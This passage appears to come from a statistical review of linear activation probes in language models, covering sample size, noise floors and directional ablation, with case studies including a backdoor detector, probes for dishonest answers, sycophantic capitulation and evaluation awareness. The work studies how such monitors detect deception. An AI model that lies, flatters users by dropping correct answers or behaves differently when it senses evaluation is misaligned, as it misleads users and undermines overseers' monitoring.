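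The tasks varied greatly in difficulty. The standard setting used up to 1,024 training examples. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 1.000 for predicting whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", 0.961 for whether a named person is a journalist, and 0.695 for whether a commonsense claim is true.

An AUROC of 0.695 could mean that the activations contain little linear information about the label, or that 1,024 examples are too few. In the two-cloud model with 4,096 dimensions, a mean-difference probe fitted on 1,024 examples would score about 0.70 even if the ideal direction scored 0.90. Doubling the data would raise the probe's score to about 0.75. If the real learning curve had already levelled off by 1,024 examples, that would count against a shortage of examples as the explanation.

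A flat curve near chance is harder to interpret because probes improve slowly at first. In the synthetic case with an 84% ceiling, going from 50 to 100 examples per class raises expected accuracy only from 56% to 59%. Few test sets are large enough to show that rise.

Label errors increase the number of examples a probe needs. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and a majority of the models disagreed with the dataset's label for 25% of them. The models make mistakes too, but if a quarter of the labels really were flipped at random, the class means would be half as far apart, and a mean-difference probe would need four times as many examples to estimate the direction equally well.

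### Probes fitted on one to ten positives

Barez and colleagues describe a highly accurate backdoor detector that Anthropic built in 2024 from a single pair of examples. Anthropic answered the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" once with "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference between the two activations as the probe's direction. Anthropic left open whether this would work for deception that arose naturally.

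*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026; first presented at a 2025 workshop) studies the case where negative examples are plentiful and positive ones are rare. One task was to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, with 1,750 negatives. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with 340 negatives. The second task used MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Both datasets included only cases where the model knew the right answer.

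Tyagi and Heimersheim compared training on all the negatives with training on equal numbers of each class. The table shows the average change from using all the negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is the share of positives that a probe correctly flags when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
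| Spam emails | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1 to 10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50 to 150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The formula for the mean-difference direction's error suggests why the gain is modest. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the error variance per coordinate is σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). For five positives, increasing the negatives from 5 to 1,750 reduces the sum in brackets from 0.40 to 0.20. Adding negatives to a balanced dataset can at most halve the error variance, which doubling both classes would also do.

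Tyagi and Heimersheim gave between one and ten real spam emails to GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, and asked it to write more. Doubling the number of positives this way improved the five best probes by 0.026 in AUROC and 0.104 in recall, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Tripling the number worked best across all 13 probe designs. Performance fell at 10 or 20 times the original number, particularly when there were very few real emails. Some of the generated emails were nearly alike, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o-mini's style.

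A researcher who can't get more positives may be able to increase the separation instead. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that a prompt directing the model's attention to the property made probes significantly more accurate on moderation, question-answering and sentiment tasks. Larger models may also help. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam task, probes on larger Qwen3 models tended to need fewer positives, though not at every step up in size.

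Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is a simple concept for modern language models, so success in detecting it doesn't guarantee success in detecting complex misalignment. They also probed only one layer per model.

### A claim of absence in small models

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, probed seven language models for signs that an answer would be wrong. For models below 400 million parameters, they concluded, "No reliable activation-level hallucination signal exists at this scale." This is a single preprint, and its main results come from 500 questions in one trivia dataset, TriviaQA.

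The team labelled each answer by whether it matched the reference answer, and recorded activations just before the answer began and at its first four tokens. They reduced the activations to between 97 and 184 principal components, enough to keep 95% of the variance, and fitted a regularised logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation. They compared the probes with simpler scores based on the model's confidence in its output. They describe no shuffled-label or planted-signal control.

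Small models answer few trivia questions correctly, so the probes had few examples of correct answers. The table adds the standard deviation of a chance score, calculated from the formula Hai and Li give. It covers the three models that the paper groups as "sub-400M" (though one has 410 million parameters) and, for comparison, the two largest.

| Model | Correct answers | Chance standard deviation | AUROC before the answer | AUROC at the fourth token | Best AUROC at any position |
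|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 66 | 0.038 | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-160M | 48 | 0.044 | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0.583 |
| Pythia-410M | 105 | 0.032 | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.668 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 219 | 0.026 | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 320 | 0.027 | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.671 |

For GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M, the results before the answer look like a weak signal rather than a null result. Their scores are 3.1 and 4.1 standard deviations above chance, while choosing the best of 12 or 24 layers would raise the 5% threshold to at most about 2.6 or 2.9 standard deviations. The formula assumes a fresh test set, so a permutation null that repeats the layer selection would be a better check. GPT-2 Small's best AUROC is slightly higher than those of the two 7B models.

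The paper supports its claim partly with p-values above 0.59 for the three small models. These come from t-tests that compare the probe's score before the answer with its score at the fourth token, so they test whether the signal changes during the answer. A signal of constant strength would also give a high p-value.

Pythia-160M is the only model with a plausible null result. Its probe was trained on only about 38 correct answers per fold. For a single preselected layer, the minimum detectable effect is a fitted AUROC of about 0.61. If the noise were equal across 150 principal components, a direction would need an ideal AUROC of about 0.75 to reach that score. The test could miss weaker signals fairly often, and it could also miss any signal in the 5% of variance that the team discarded.

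There is still some evidence that the two models really differ. Under the same assumptions, a signal as strong as the one behind Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC of 0.630 before the answer would give Pythia-160M an average AUROC of about 0.59, because its sample is smaller. Pythia-160M's measured AUROC of 0.481 is about 2.5 standard deviations below that. Pythia-160M is therefore unlikely to have a signal as strong as Qwen's at that position, but it could have a weaker one.

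Roy and colleagues advise against relying on these probes to monitor such small models. That advice is easier to defend than the claim that no signal exists, because an AUROC of 0.68 is too low for most monitoring. To test whether a signal is absent, they could run Pythia-160M on 5,000 questions, which would yield about 480 correct answers at the same accuracy, and plant a signal of known size. This would take little compute, since the original experiment took about 0.9 GPU-hours for all seven models.

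### Which properties tolerate small samples

The table gives rough estimates, based on the two-cloud model, of how many examples per class a mean-difference probe needs for its AUROC to come within 0.05 of the ideal. In real activations, variance is uneven across dimensions, so the 100-dimension column may be more realistic for some networks.

| Separation (ρ) | Ideal AUROC | Examples per class, 4,096 dimensions | Examples per class, 100 dimensions |
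|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 13,000 | 320 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 3,700 | 90 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 250 | 6 |
| 8 | almost 1 | 12 | 1 |

A very small sample can be enough to fit a probe for a property that an ideal probe could decode almost perfectly. Such properties probably include the phrase "living room", the backdoor in Anthropic's model, and Varshney's distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. Spam detection seems to be close to this, since adding negative examples stopped improving AUROC once there were 50 or more positive ones.

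Probes for commonsense truth and for the correctness of a model's own answers need much more data. They score around 0.7 even with hundreds of examples, and without a learning curve or a planted signal, we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the fitting. A null result from 50 examples per class is very weak evidence that a model doesn't represent properties like these.

A task can also be easy for a reason unrelated to the property of interest. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single SAE feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. A probe could learn that cue from a few examples, but this wouldn't show how many it needs to recognise AI writing by its content.

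## Comparing two estimated directions: refusal before and after quantization

Researchers often want to know whether two directions are the same, such as the refusal directions before and after quantizing a model, or the truthfulness directions for two kinds of statement. They usually measure the cosine between the two estimated directions. Sampling error lowers a probe's held-out accuracy and also pulls this cosine toward zero, so one shared direction can look like two unrelated ones.

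### How sampling error shrinks a cosine

Suppose two researchers study the synthetic case from earlier, with 4,096 dimensions, a separation ρ of 2 and 50 examples per class. Each collects a separate sample and computes a mean-difference direction. Their estimates are r + e₁ and r + e₂, where r is the true direction and e₁ and e₂ are independent errors.

The dot product of the two estimates has four terms: r·r, r·e₂, e₁·r and e₁·e₂. The errors average zero and are independent, so the last three terms average zero, leaving an expected dot product of ρ²σ². But each estimate's squared length still averages ρ²σ² + 2dσ²/n, as before. Dividing one by the other gives

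cosine between two full samples ≈ ρ² / (ρ² + 2d/n) = 1/(1 + 2/κ).

The errors lengthen both vectors without increasing their overlap. Here κ is 0.049 and the expected cosine between the two estimates is 0.024, an angle of nearly 89 degrees. That cosine is the square of 0.154, the cosine between one estimate and the true direction.

Individual pairs vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.016. A one-sided test at the 5% level would fail to distinguish more than half of them from pairs of unrelated directions.

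A researcher with only one dataset can split it in half and compare the two halves. Each half has n/2 examples per class, which doubles the error variance:

split-half cosine ≈ 1/(1 + 4/κ).

Varshney calls this the noise floor, the similarity that two independent estimates of the same direction reach. In the synthetic case it is 0.012.

### Using self-agreement as a scale

The Spearman–Brown formula, 2c/(1 + c), converts a split-half similarity c into the similarity expected between two full samples. Substituting c = 1/(1 + 4/κ) gives exactly 1/(1 + 2/κ). *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) analyses an estimator that applies this formula and then takes the square root. For directions, that square root is the expected cosine between the full-sample estimate and the true direction. A researcher who doesn't know ρ can therefore estimate the direction's accuracy by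 splitting the data.

This works poorly when the signal is very weak. In the synthetic case, the split-half cosine averages 0.012 with a standard deviation of 0.016. Averaging over many random splits reduces the standard deviation only to about 0.011, because all the splits reuse the same 100 examples.

Self-agreement also matters when the two directions represent different properties. If their true cosine is c, the observed cosine is roughly c × √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the full-sample self-agreements of the two estimates. Dividing the observed cosine by √(R₁R₂) is Charles Spearman's correction for attenuation (1904). *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the same correction for comparing the decision scores of two observers. The correction assumes that the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated.

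*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) shows how much this scale can change the interpretation of a cosine. The study used recordings of ten speakers to build directions for emotions in a speech model. When it built the directions from separate halves of the speakers, anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60, but anger had a cosine of only 0.65 with itself. The 0.60 is therefore little evidence that anger and surprise have distinct directions. Sadness was clearly distinct, since its cosine with itself was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion.

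The study also found that when every direction was estimated from all ten speakers, roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions reflected the shared voices. Sharing data between two estimates can therefore raise their cosine, whereas independent sampling error lowers it.

### Refusal at eight and four bits

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, for instance 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory. The refusal direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. People who use this direction to monitor or steer a model usually estimate it at full precision, so they need it to still work after quantization.

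Chhabra and Khalili reported in 2025 that the refusal directions in Llama-2-7B and its quantized version had a cosine of 0.996. Varshney points out that they did not report how many prompts they used, which makes the figure hard to interpret.

If a researcher ran the same 50 prompts per class through a model before and after quantization, and quantization barely changed the activations, the two estimates would share almost all their sampling error. With as much noise as in the synthetic case, each estimate would have a cosine of only 0.154 with the true direction, but their cosine with each other would be close to 1, mainly because quantization had preserved the noise.

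Varshney measured separations of 33 to 61 at six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1,536 dimensions, with 256 prompts per class. The formula predicted split-half cosines between 0.978 and 0.994, and the measured values were within 0.0008 of the predictions.

His simulations of the formula covered 11 combinations of n, d and ρ, with κ from 0.77 to 627. Two combinations had a κ of 12.5 but different sample sizes (512 and 2,048 per class) and separations (10 and 5). Their average split-half cosines were 0.7579 and 0.7577, against a prediction of 0.7576.

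For the quantization test, Varshney used 89 prompts per class and simulated quantizing the weights. The table compares the full-precision refusal direction with each quantized version.

| | 8-bit (INT8) | 4-bit (INT4) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the full-precision direction | 0.9999 | 0.9647 |
| Split-half cosine within the quantized model | 0.9827 | 0.9803 |
| Split-half cosine within the full-precision model | 0.9825 | 0.9825 |
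| Split-half cosine from the formula | 0.9820 | 0.9820 |
| Verdict | No movement detected | Rotation |

Each quantized model needs its own split-half comparison because quantization error varies from prompt to prompt, which can make the estimated direction noisier without rotating the underlying one. At 4 bits, the split-half cosine was only 0.0022 lower than at full precision. The cosine between the 4-bit and full-precision directions was 0.0156 below the split-half value, so extra noise doesn't explain the gap.

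Varshney's rule is to report a rotation if the cosine is more than two standard deviations below the quantized model's split-half average. The standard deviation across 200 random splits was 0.0052, so the rule cannot detect a shortfall of less than 0.0104. At 4 bits, the cutoff is a cosine of about 0.970, or 14 degrees. The measured angle was 15 degrees, just enough to count as a rotation.

But the rule is conservative, because the split-half comparison uses small samples with no prompts in common, while the comparison across precisions uses all the prompts in both models. Without any rotation or extra noise, the cosine across precisions would be close to 1. The evidence for a 4-bit rotation is therefore stronger than the narrow margin suggests, and the rule could miss rotations that a better-calibrated test would find.

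For the 8-bit model, Varshney claims only that he detected no movement, because he did not run an equivalence test against a margin chosen in advance. But the measured angle was less than one degree, which makes a large change on these prompts unlikely.

A monitor can fail even when its direction is stable. In a separate synthetic test, Varshney shifted all of a probe's scores by a constant. AUROC stayed at 0.804, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When he weakened the signal instead, refitting recovered only 17% to 37% of the loss. A cosine or an AUROC alone can't distinguish these problems, so Varshney recommends also regressing the quantized model's scores on the full-precision scores.

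### Why refusal is an easy case

The formula contains ρ squared, so a separation of 61 makes the refusal direction very easy to estimate. The table compares this case with the synthetic one.

| Case | Examples per class | κ | Split-half cosine | Cosine between two full samples | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, ρ = 2, d = 4,096 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.154 |
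| Synthetic, ρ = 2, d = 4,096 | 2,048 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.707 |
| Synthetic, ρ = 2, d = 4,096 | 20,480 | 20 | 0.833 | 0.909 | 0.953 |
| Refusal, ρ = 61, d = 1,536 | 89 | 218 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| Refusal, ρ = 61, d = 1,536 | 256 | 627 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

A split-half cosine of 0.9 would take about 15 prompts per class in the refusal case and about 37,000 in the synthetic case. With refusal, sampling error affects the second or third decimal place of the cosine, which matters only because the claim is about the difference between 0.996 and 1. For a weak property, sampling error can determine whether the two directions look related at all.

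Whether Chhabra and Khalili's 0.996 exceeds the noise floor depends on how ρ scales with model size. Varshney tried two assumptions for Llama-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions. If ρ stays at 61, the floor for 512 prompts per class is 0.992. If the separation per dimension stays the same instead, ρ rises to 100 and the floor is 0.997. Varshney argues only that readers can't evaluate the original conclusion without the sample size and the separation, not that the conclusion is wrong.

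An estimate of ρ needs a correction for sampling error, because that error makes the estimated direction longer. In Varshney's simulations with 2,048 dimensions and 256 examples per class, the uncorrected estimates were 5.00 for a true value of 3 and 4.03 for a true value of 0.5. Subtracting the expected error gave 2.99 and 0.44. Without this correction, κ is about 2 even when there is no signal, and the formula then predicts a cosine of 0.5 between the directions estimated from two full samples.

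The measured ρ also depends on the prompts. Some of Varshney's harmless prompts originally asked the model to summarise a passage that was missing. After he fixed them, ρ fell from 40.9 to 34.3 at one early layer and rose from 54.9 to 59.0 at a later one. The harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets, so ρ probably also reflects differences in style and topic. These results come from one preprint, one small model and one pair of datasets. Other properties may be much less strongly separated.

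### Uneven variance and the Mahalanobis cosine

The derivation assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) provides a test of that assumption in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but most of the variance lies along far fewer. The paper puts the effective dimension at fewer than 100 in one place and fewer than 200 in another.

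They fitted logistic-regression probes on datasets covering several kinds of truth and lying, then tested each probe on the other datasets. The datasets included definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, ethical judgments and sycophantic lying, in which the model changed its answer to agree with the user.

The ordinary cosine between probes was close to zero for most pairs, including one pair with almost perfect transfer and another with very little. The probe for definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, while the AUROC for sycophancy and definitional truth was only 0.60.

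Ying and colleagues used a second measure, the Mahalanobis cosine. For weight vectors w_A and w_B and the covariance matrix C of the test activations, it is

w_AᵀCw_B / √(w_AᵀCw_A × w_BᵀCw_B).

The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, and the terms under the square root are the variances of those scores. The measure is therefore the correlation between the two sets of scores. Differences between the probes' weights have little effect on it if they lie along directions where the activations hardly vary.

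The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of data, all with low effective dimension, the Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine explained between 1% and 55%.

Part of this success follows from the definition, because a probe that gives nearly the same scores as a good probe trained on the test domain must also work well there. The measure requires activations and a trained probe from the test domain, so it can't predict transfer to a domain that nobody has probed. It is still much better than the ordinary cosine for deciding whether two probes detect the same thing.

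#### What survives without equal noise

The formula for the average cosine between mean-difference directions still works when variance differs across dimensions, provided that σ² is the average variance per dimension. Varshney notes that his measured split-half values would match the formula in either case, so they are not evidence that the noise is equal in every dimension.

Unequal noise across dimensions widens the scatter of the cosine around its average. For two unrelated mean-difference directions, the standard deviation of the cosine is about one over the square root of the effective dimension, measured by the participation ratio. The standard deviation is 0.011 with equal noise in 8,192 dimensions, but 0.1 with an effective dimension of 100, in which case a cosine of 0.15 could easily occur by chance.

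The number of examples needed can also vary greatly with how the variance is spread across dimensions. Suppose almost all the variance in the synthetic case were spread evenly over 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the classes were two standard deviations apart along one of those 100. With 50 examples per class, κ would be 2, and the directions estimated from two full samples would have an expected cosine of 0.5 instead of 0.024.

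If the classes instead differed along one of the low-variance dimensions, an ideal probe might separate them perfectly while noise from the other 100 dominated the mean difference. Truthfulness may be closer to this case. Ying and colleagues found that true and false statements were mixed together in a plot of the highest-variance directions, which suggests that truthfulness lies in lower-variance directions.

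Whether the Mahalanobis cosine helps depends on the probe. It discounts low-variance directions, where the weights of a lightly regularised logistic regression tend to be noisiest, and emphasises high-variance directions, where a mean-difference direction is noisiest. It could therefore make the comparison worse for a mean difference along a low-variance direction. Measuring self-agreement with the same probe and similarity measure avoids having to assume which case applies.

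### Six metacognition directions

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models have six structurally independent internal states. The claim depends on these reliability figures because it is based partly on low cosines between probes.

The states are evaluation awareness, self-assessed capability, perceived risk, computational effort, audience expertise and intentionality. Li and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of prompts for each one. For evaluation awareness, one prompt in each pair said that the answer would be scored, and the other said that a friend was asking casually. Li and colleagues fitted a logistic-regression probe at every layer, chose the most accurate layer for each state, and compared the weight vectors. The largest cosine in any of the five models was 0.25, and the average absolute value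 was about 0.06 or less.

Interpreting these numbers requires knowing each probe's self-agreement. The correction for attenuation in the table assumes that both probes in a pair are equally reliable and have independent errors.

| Self-agreement of each probe | True cosine if the observed value is 0.06 | True cosine if the observed value is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
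| 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | Not possible under these assumptions |

Li and colleagues do not report self-agreement from split halves, repeated fits or bootstrap samples. They could measure it by splitting the base questions in half, keeping both prompts in each pair together, and fitting every probe once on each half. Comparing the two fits of each probe would give six self-agreement figures per model.

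In Qwen3-14B, most of the probes were most accurate at layers 4 to 6, but the probe for audience expertise was most accurate at layer 18. The direction representing a single property may change between those layers, so a low cosine between probes at different layers needs a baseline that measures how closely one property's directions agree across the same layers.

The two-cloud model gives a rough estimate of the self-agreement. Qwen3-14B has 5,120 dimensions, and its probes, trained on about 160 examples per class, averaged 85% accuracy. A mean-difference probe with that accuracy and sample size would have a self-agreement of only about 0.23. The largest observed cosine, 0.25 between evaluation awareness and intentionality, would then be about as high as we would expect for two estimates of a single direction. This calculation assumes equal noise and a different kind of probe, so it shows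 only that the published cosines are compatible with substantial overlap.

Some of the low cosines probably reflect poor probes, since a direction that is mostly noise would also produce low cosines. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the probe for intentionality was only 50% accurate even at its best layer, and the one for audience expertise was 55% accurate. All the cosines in that model were below 0.08. In Llama-4-Scout, the probe for audience expertise was 43% accurate, and its cosine with each of the other five was 0.00.

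Among the larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama-4-Scout have layer accuracies that are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that their test sets had about seven examples instead of the 80 implied by the stated sample size. Qwen3-30B's accuracies are nearly perfect and don't show this pattern, but the paper's table of cosines for that model covers only three of the six states.

High accuracy wouldn't settle whether the probes overlap, because the truthfulness probes transferred almost perfectly despite cosines near zero. Li and colleagues tested each probe on new questions with the same framing, which is evidence that it generalises. They did not report testing whether a probe for one state also detects the others. That test, or a Mahalanobis cosine, would be more informative about overlap than the ordinary cosine.

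The mean differences seem to support the opposite conclusion. A single component accounted for 68% to 97% of the variance among the six mean-difference vectors. Li and colleagues interpret this component as a shared signal that the prompt has been modified, and argue that the trained probes isolate what is specific to each state. The component could also arise because one vector is much longer than the others. Li and colleagues also steered the five models along all six directions at once, but only 16 of the 30 resulting changes had the predicted sign.

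The six states may still be distinct. The published cosines just don't provide much evidence either way without the missing reliability figures.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) reported self-agreement in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They asked four language models to classify patients' diabetes risk, and varied the stated costs of missed cases and false alarms. For each kind of error, they estimated the direction in which activations changed when the cost ratio rose from 2 to 20. The two directions should be opposite if a model represented the costs as opposing considerations, and similar if it represented only the larger number.

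They split the training patients in half, estimated each cost direction separately on each half, and computed the cosine between the two estimates. In the first 30 layers of Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between the two different cost directions was close to the cosine between estimates of the same direction, so the directions were indistinguishable. In later layers, the cosine between the two directions fell to around 0.8, which indicates that they differed somewhat but were far from opposite.

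## Removing a poorly estimated direction from a model

To test whether a model relies on a property, researchers remove the property's estimated direction while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes. But removing a poorly estimated direction leaves most of the property in place, so behaviour could stay the same even if the model depends on it. Researchers may then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the property.

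### Directional ablation

Directional ablation subtracts each activation's component along a chosen direction. If û is the fitted direction scaled to length 1, the activation h becomes

h′ = h − (h·û)û.

The model then generates its answers from the altered activations. *Value Entanglement* (2026) also uses a version that subtracts twice the component, which reverses its sign instead of removing it. That study counts a change in behaviour as an effect only if it exceeds the changes in control attributes.

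Let c be the cosine between û and the true direction r. The projection of r onto û has length c|r|, and the component of that projection along r has length c²|r|. Ablating û therefore removes a fraction c² of the true component.

In the synthetic case with 50 examples per class, c is 0.154, so ablation removes about 2.4% of the true component. An ideal probe on the ablated activations would still be 83.8% accurate, compared with 84.1% before. If behaviour changed in proportion to the fraction removed, a 20-point effect from removing r would shrink to about half a point.

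*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean. With two classes, ablating r makes the means equal, but ablating a poor estimate of r leaves them almost as far apart as before.

For a mean-difference direction, c² is about equal to the full-sample self-agreement, so a researcher can estimate it from split halves without knowing r. For example, a split-half cosine of 0.5 implies that ablation would remove about two thirds of the true component.

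Repeating the ablation at every layer doesn't raise that fraction, because each layer's contribution loses the same share. The share may even be smaller at some layers, because a direction fitted perfectly at one layer can be a poor match at another. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared mean-difference directions for 17 concepts in 29 models and found that the directions rotate substantially from layer to layer.

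#### Redundant copies

Ablation can also fail because the network stores the property more than once. *Refit the Probe* gives the example h = (y, y), where a probe reads only the first copy of y. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly.

In that study's small sequence models, ablating a single probe direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9% on two tasks, parity and composing permutations. The study then removed directions repeatedly, refitting the probe each time, until no probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions had been removed. This reduced above-chance accuracy by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%.

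The mean difference avoids the problem in the two-copy example because it points along (1, 1), so ablating it removes both copies. The mean difference still has to be estimated well.

*Refit the Probe* recommends fitting a new probe after every ablation to check that the information is gone. If the ablated direction is a difference in class means, the new probe needs fresh examples. Ablation makes the class means exactly equal in the sample used to estimate the direction, so refitting on that sample would wrongly suggest that the information is gone.

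### The capitulation study

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied why language models give up correct answers when a user objects. They asked eight models questions from a pool of 568 in TriviaQA. After each answer, the user expressed doubt, claimed authority, expressed distress or appealed to what other people thought. A "flip" was a switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, and a "hold" was a correct answer that the model kept. Responses that didn't commit to an answer counted as neither.

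Aamir and Bin Adil studied five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models, from 1 to 8 billion. They recorded activations just before the model's second answer. For each question that produced both flips and holds, they subtracted the mean "hold" activation from the mean "flip" activation, then averaged these differences across questions. Subtracting within each question removes whatever is specific to it, such as its topic or difficulty.

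They scored a direction by leaving out one question at a time, refitting the direction on the remaining questions, and projecting the missing question's activations onto it. To pass the quality gate, a direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 and a score more than two standard deviations above the average of 20 shuffled-label runs.

No direction passed in models of 3 billion parameters or fewer. Qwen-7B scored 0.778, Qwen-14B 0.720 and Llama-8B 0.710. A positive control, which distinguished conversations with pushback from those without it, scored 1.000 in every model. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that each failure was "a measured absence".

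Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) had drawn a similar conclusion earlier. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reported AUROCs of 0.582 for Qwen-1.5B on 48 matched questions and 0.548 for Llama-1B on 40. In a pilot with 13 questions, the direction scored 0.81 on its own training examples but 0.53 when whole questions were held out.

These results rule out a direction that is easy to find with a few dozen questions, but not one that requires more data. In the larger study, the Qwen-1.5B direction has 1,536 dimensions and came from 61 matched questions. If each question counts as one example per class in the two-cloud model, a direction would need an ideal AUROC of about 0.95 to average 0.70 after fitting. The positive control was much easier to find than that, so it couldn't show whether the pipeline would find a moderately strong signal.

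The best layer for Qwen-1.5B also moved from 5 in the earlier study to 23 in the later one. The wording of the pushback changed between the studies, but the shift is still a reason to doubt that either selection was reliable. But sample size does not explain the jump between Qwen-3B and Qwen-7B, because they had 66 and 75 matched questions, and the larger model's wider activations make estimation harder.

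### Three ablations

Aamir and Bin Adil ablated three of the directions at every layer and tested the models on questions they had not used for fitting. They compared only questions that each model initially answered correctly both with and without ablation.

| Model | AUROC | Matched questions for fitting | Questions in ablation test | Flip rate before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
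|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 61 | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-8B | 0.710 (passed) | 84 | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.778 (passed) | 75 | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

The Qwen-7B test had 600 episodes, with four types of pushback per question. Ablation reduced the number of flips by about 29, or roughly a quarter. The share of responses that gave no definite answer barely changed, so an increase in such responses does not explain the reduction.

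The interval comes from resampling whole questions, which is appropriate because responses to the same question are related. It does not account for errors in the labels, which a language model assigned by judging the answers. One of the researchers agreed with 81% of these labels in a sample of 200 episodes, all from Qwen-1.5B and Llama-1B.

The Qwen-1.5B result is inconclusive. Its interval includes a fall of 4.8 points, the same as in Qwen-7B, but narrowly excludes a fall of about 6.5 points, which would match Qwen-7B's in relative terms.

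Llama-8B's interval excludes an effect as large as Qwen-7B's. But the ablation software made Llama-8B fall into repetition loops in 13% of episodes, both with and without ablation, compared with under 1% in the software used for the main behavioural tests. This shouldn't bias the comparison between episodes with and without ablation, but it makes the result less representative of the model's normal behaviour.

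#### Probe quality or model differences

Aamir and Bin Adil interpret the three results as evidence that "probe quality, not statistical significance, predicts causal relevance". They caution against generalising a specific threshold from three models.

Even the pattern is doubtful. In order of AUROC, the changes were −2.1, +1.4 and −4.8 points, so the effect did not grow steadily with probe quality. The two Qwen models differ by only about one standard error. Qwen-7B and Llama-8B differ by about 2.5 standard errors, but they come from different developers, and only Llama-8B had frequent repetition loops. Because only one direction was tested per model, any other difference between the models could explain the result as well as probe quality does.

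AUROC combines two quantities, the strength of the property in the activations and the precision of the estimated direction. The two-cloud model puts c² at roughly 6% for Qwen-1.5B, 8% for Llama-8B and 10% for Qwen-7B. The real values may be much higher because activations have uneven variance, but these estimates show that a null result is possible even if the model depends heavily on the true direction. The three values are so similar that estimation error alone would not predict an effect in only one model.

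A better test would vary probe quality within one model. Aamir and Bin Adil could refit the Qwen-7B direction on 20, 40 and 75 matched questions, measure each version's self-agreement, and ablate each one. If estimation error limits the effect of ablation, that effect should grow with self-agreement. The test set would need nearly 700 questions instead of 150 to detect a fall of 2.4 points with 80% power.

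Ablating random directions in Qwen-7B would also help. The study's negative control was the failed direction in Qwen-1.5B, which can't show how Qwen-7B responds to an arbitrary ablation. *Refit the Probe* used random directions that carried about as much variance as the probe's direction, so that ablating either removed a similar amount of activity.

Researchers may also be looking in the wrong part of the network. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that steering was most effective at a few attention heads in the middle layers. Aamir and Bin Adil scanned every attention head in their eight models and found no sign that heads held a strong signal where the residual stream held a weak one. The question remains open because the two studies used different prompts and positions.

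### Confounds within the classes

A mean difference can point the wrong way even with plenty of data. The 2026 post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* attributes failed ablations to confounds, features such as formality or sentence length that vary within each class but also differ on average between the classes. The mean difference then combines the direction that drives behaviour with the confound's direction.

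The post covers refusal and sycophancy in four model families. Ablating the mean-difference direction for refusal in Gemma-2 raised refusals by 3 percentage points. The mean difference was then refitted after removing the direction with the most variation within classes and whitening the activations (rescaling them to equalize variance across directions). Ablating the new direction reduced refusals by 17 points.

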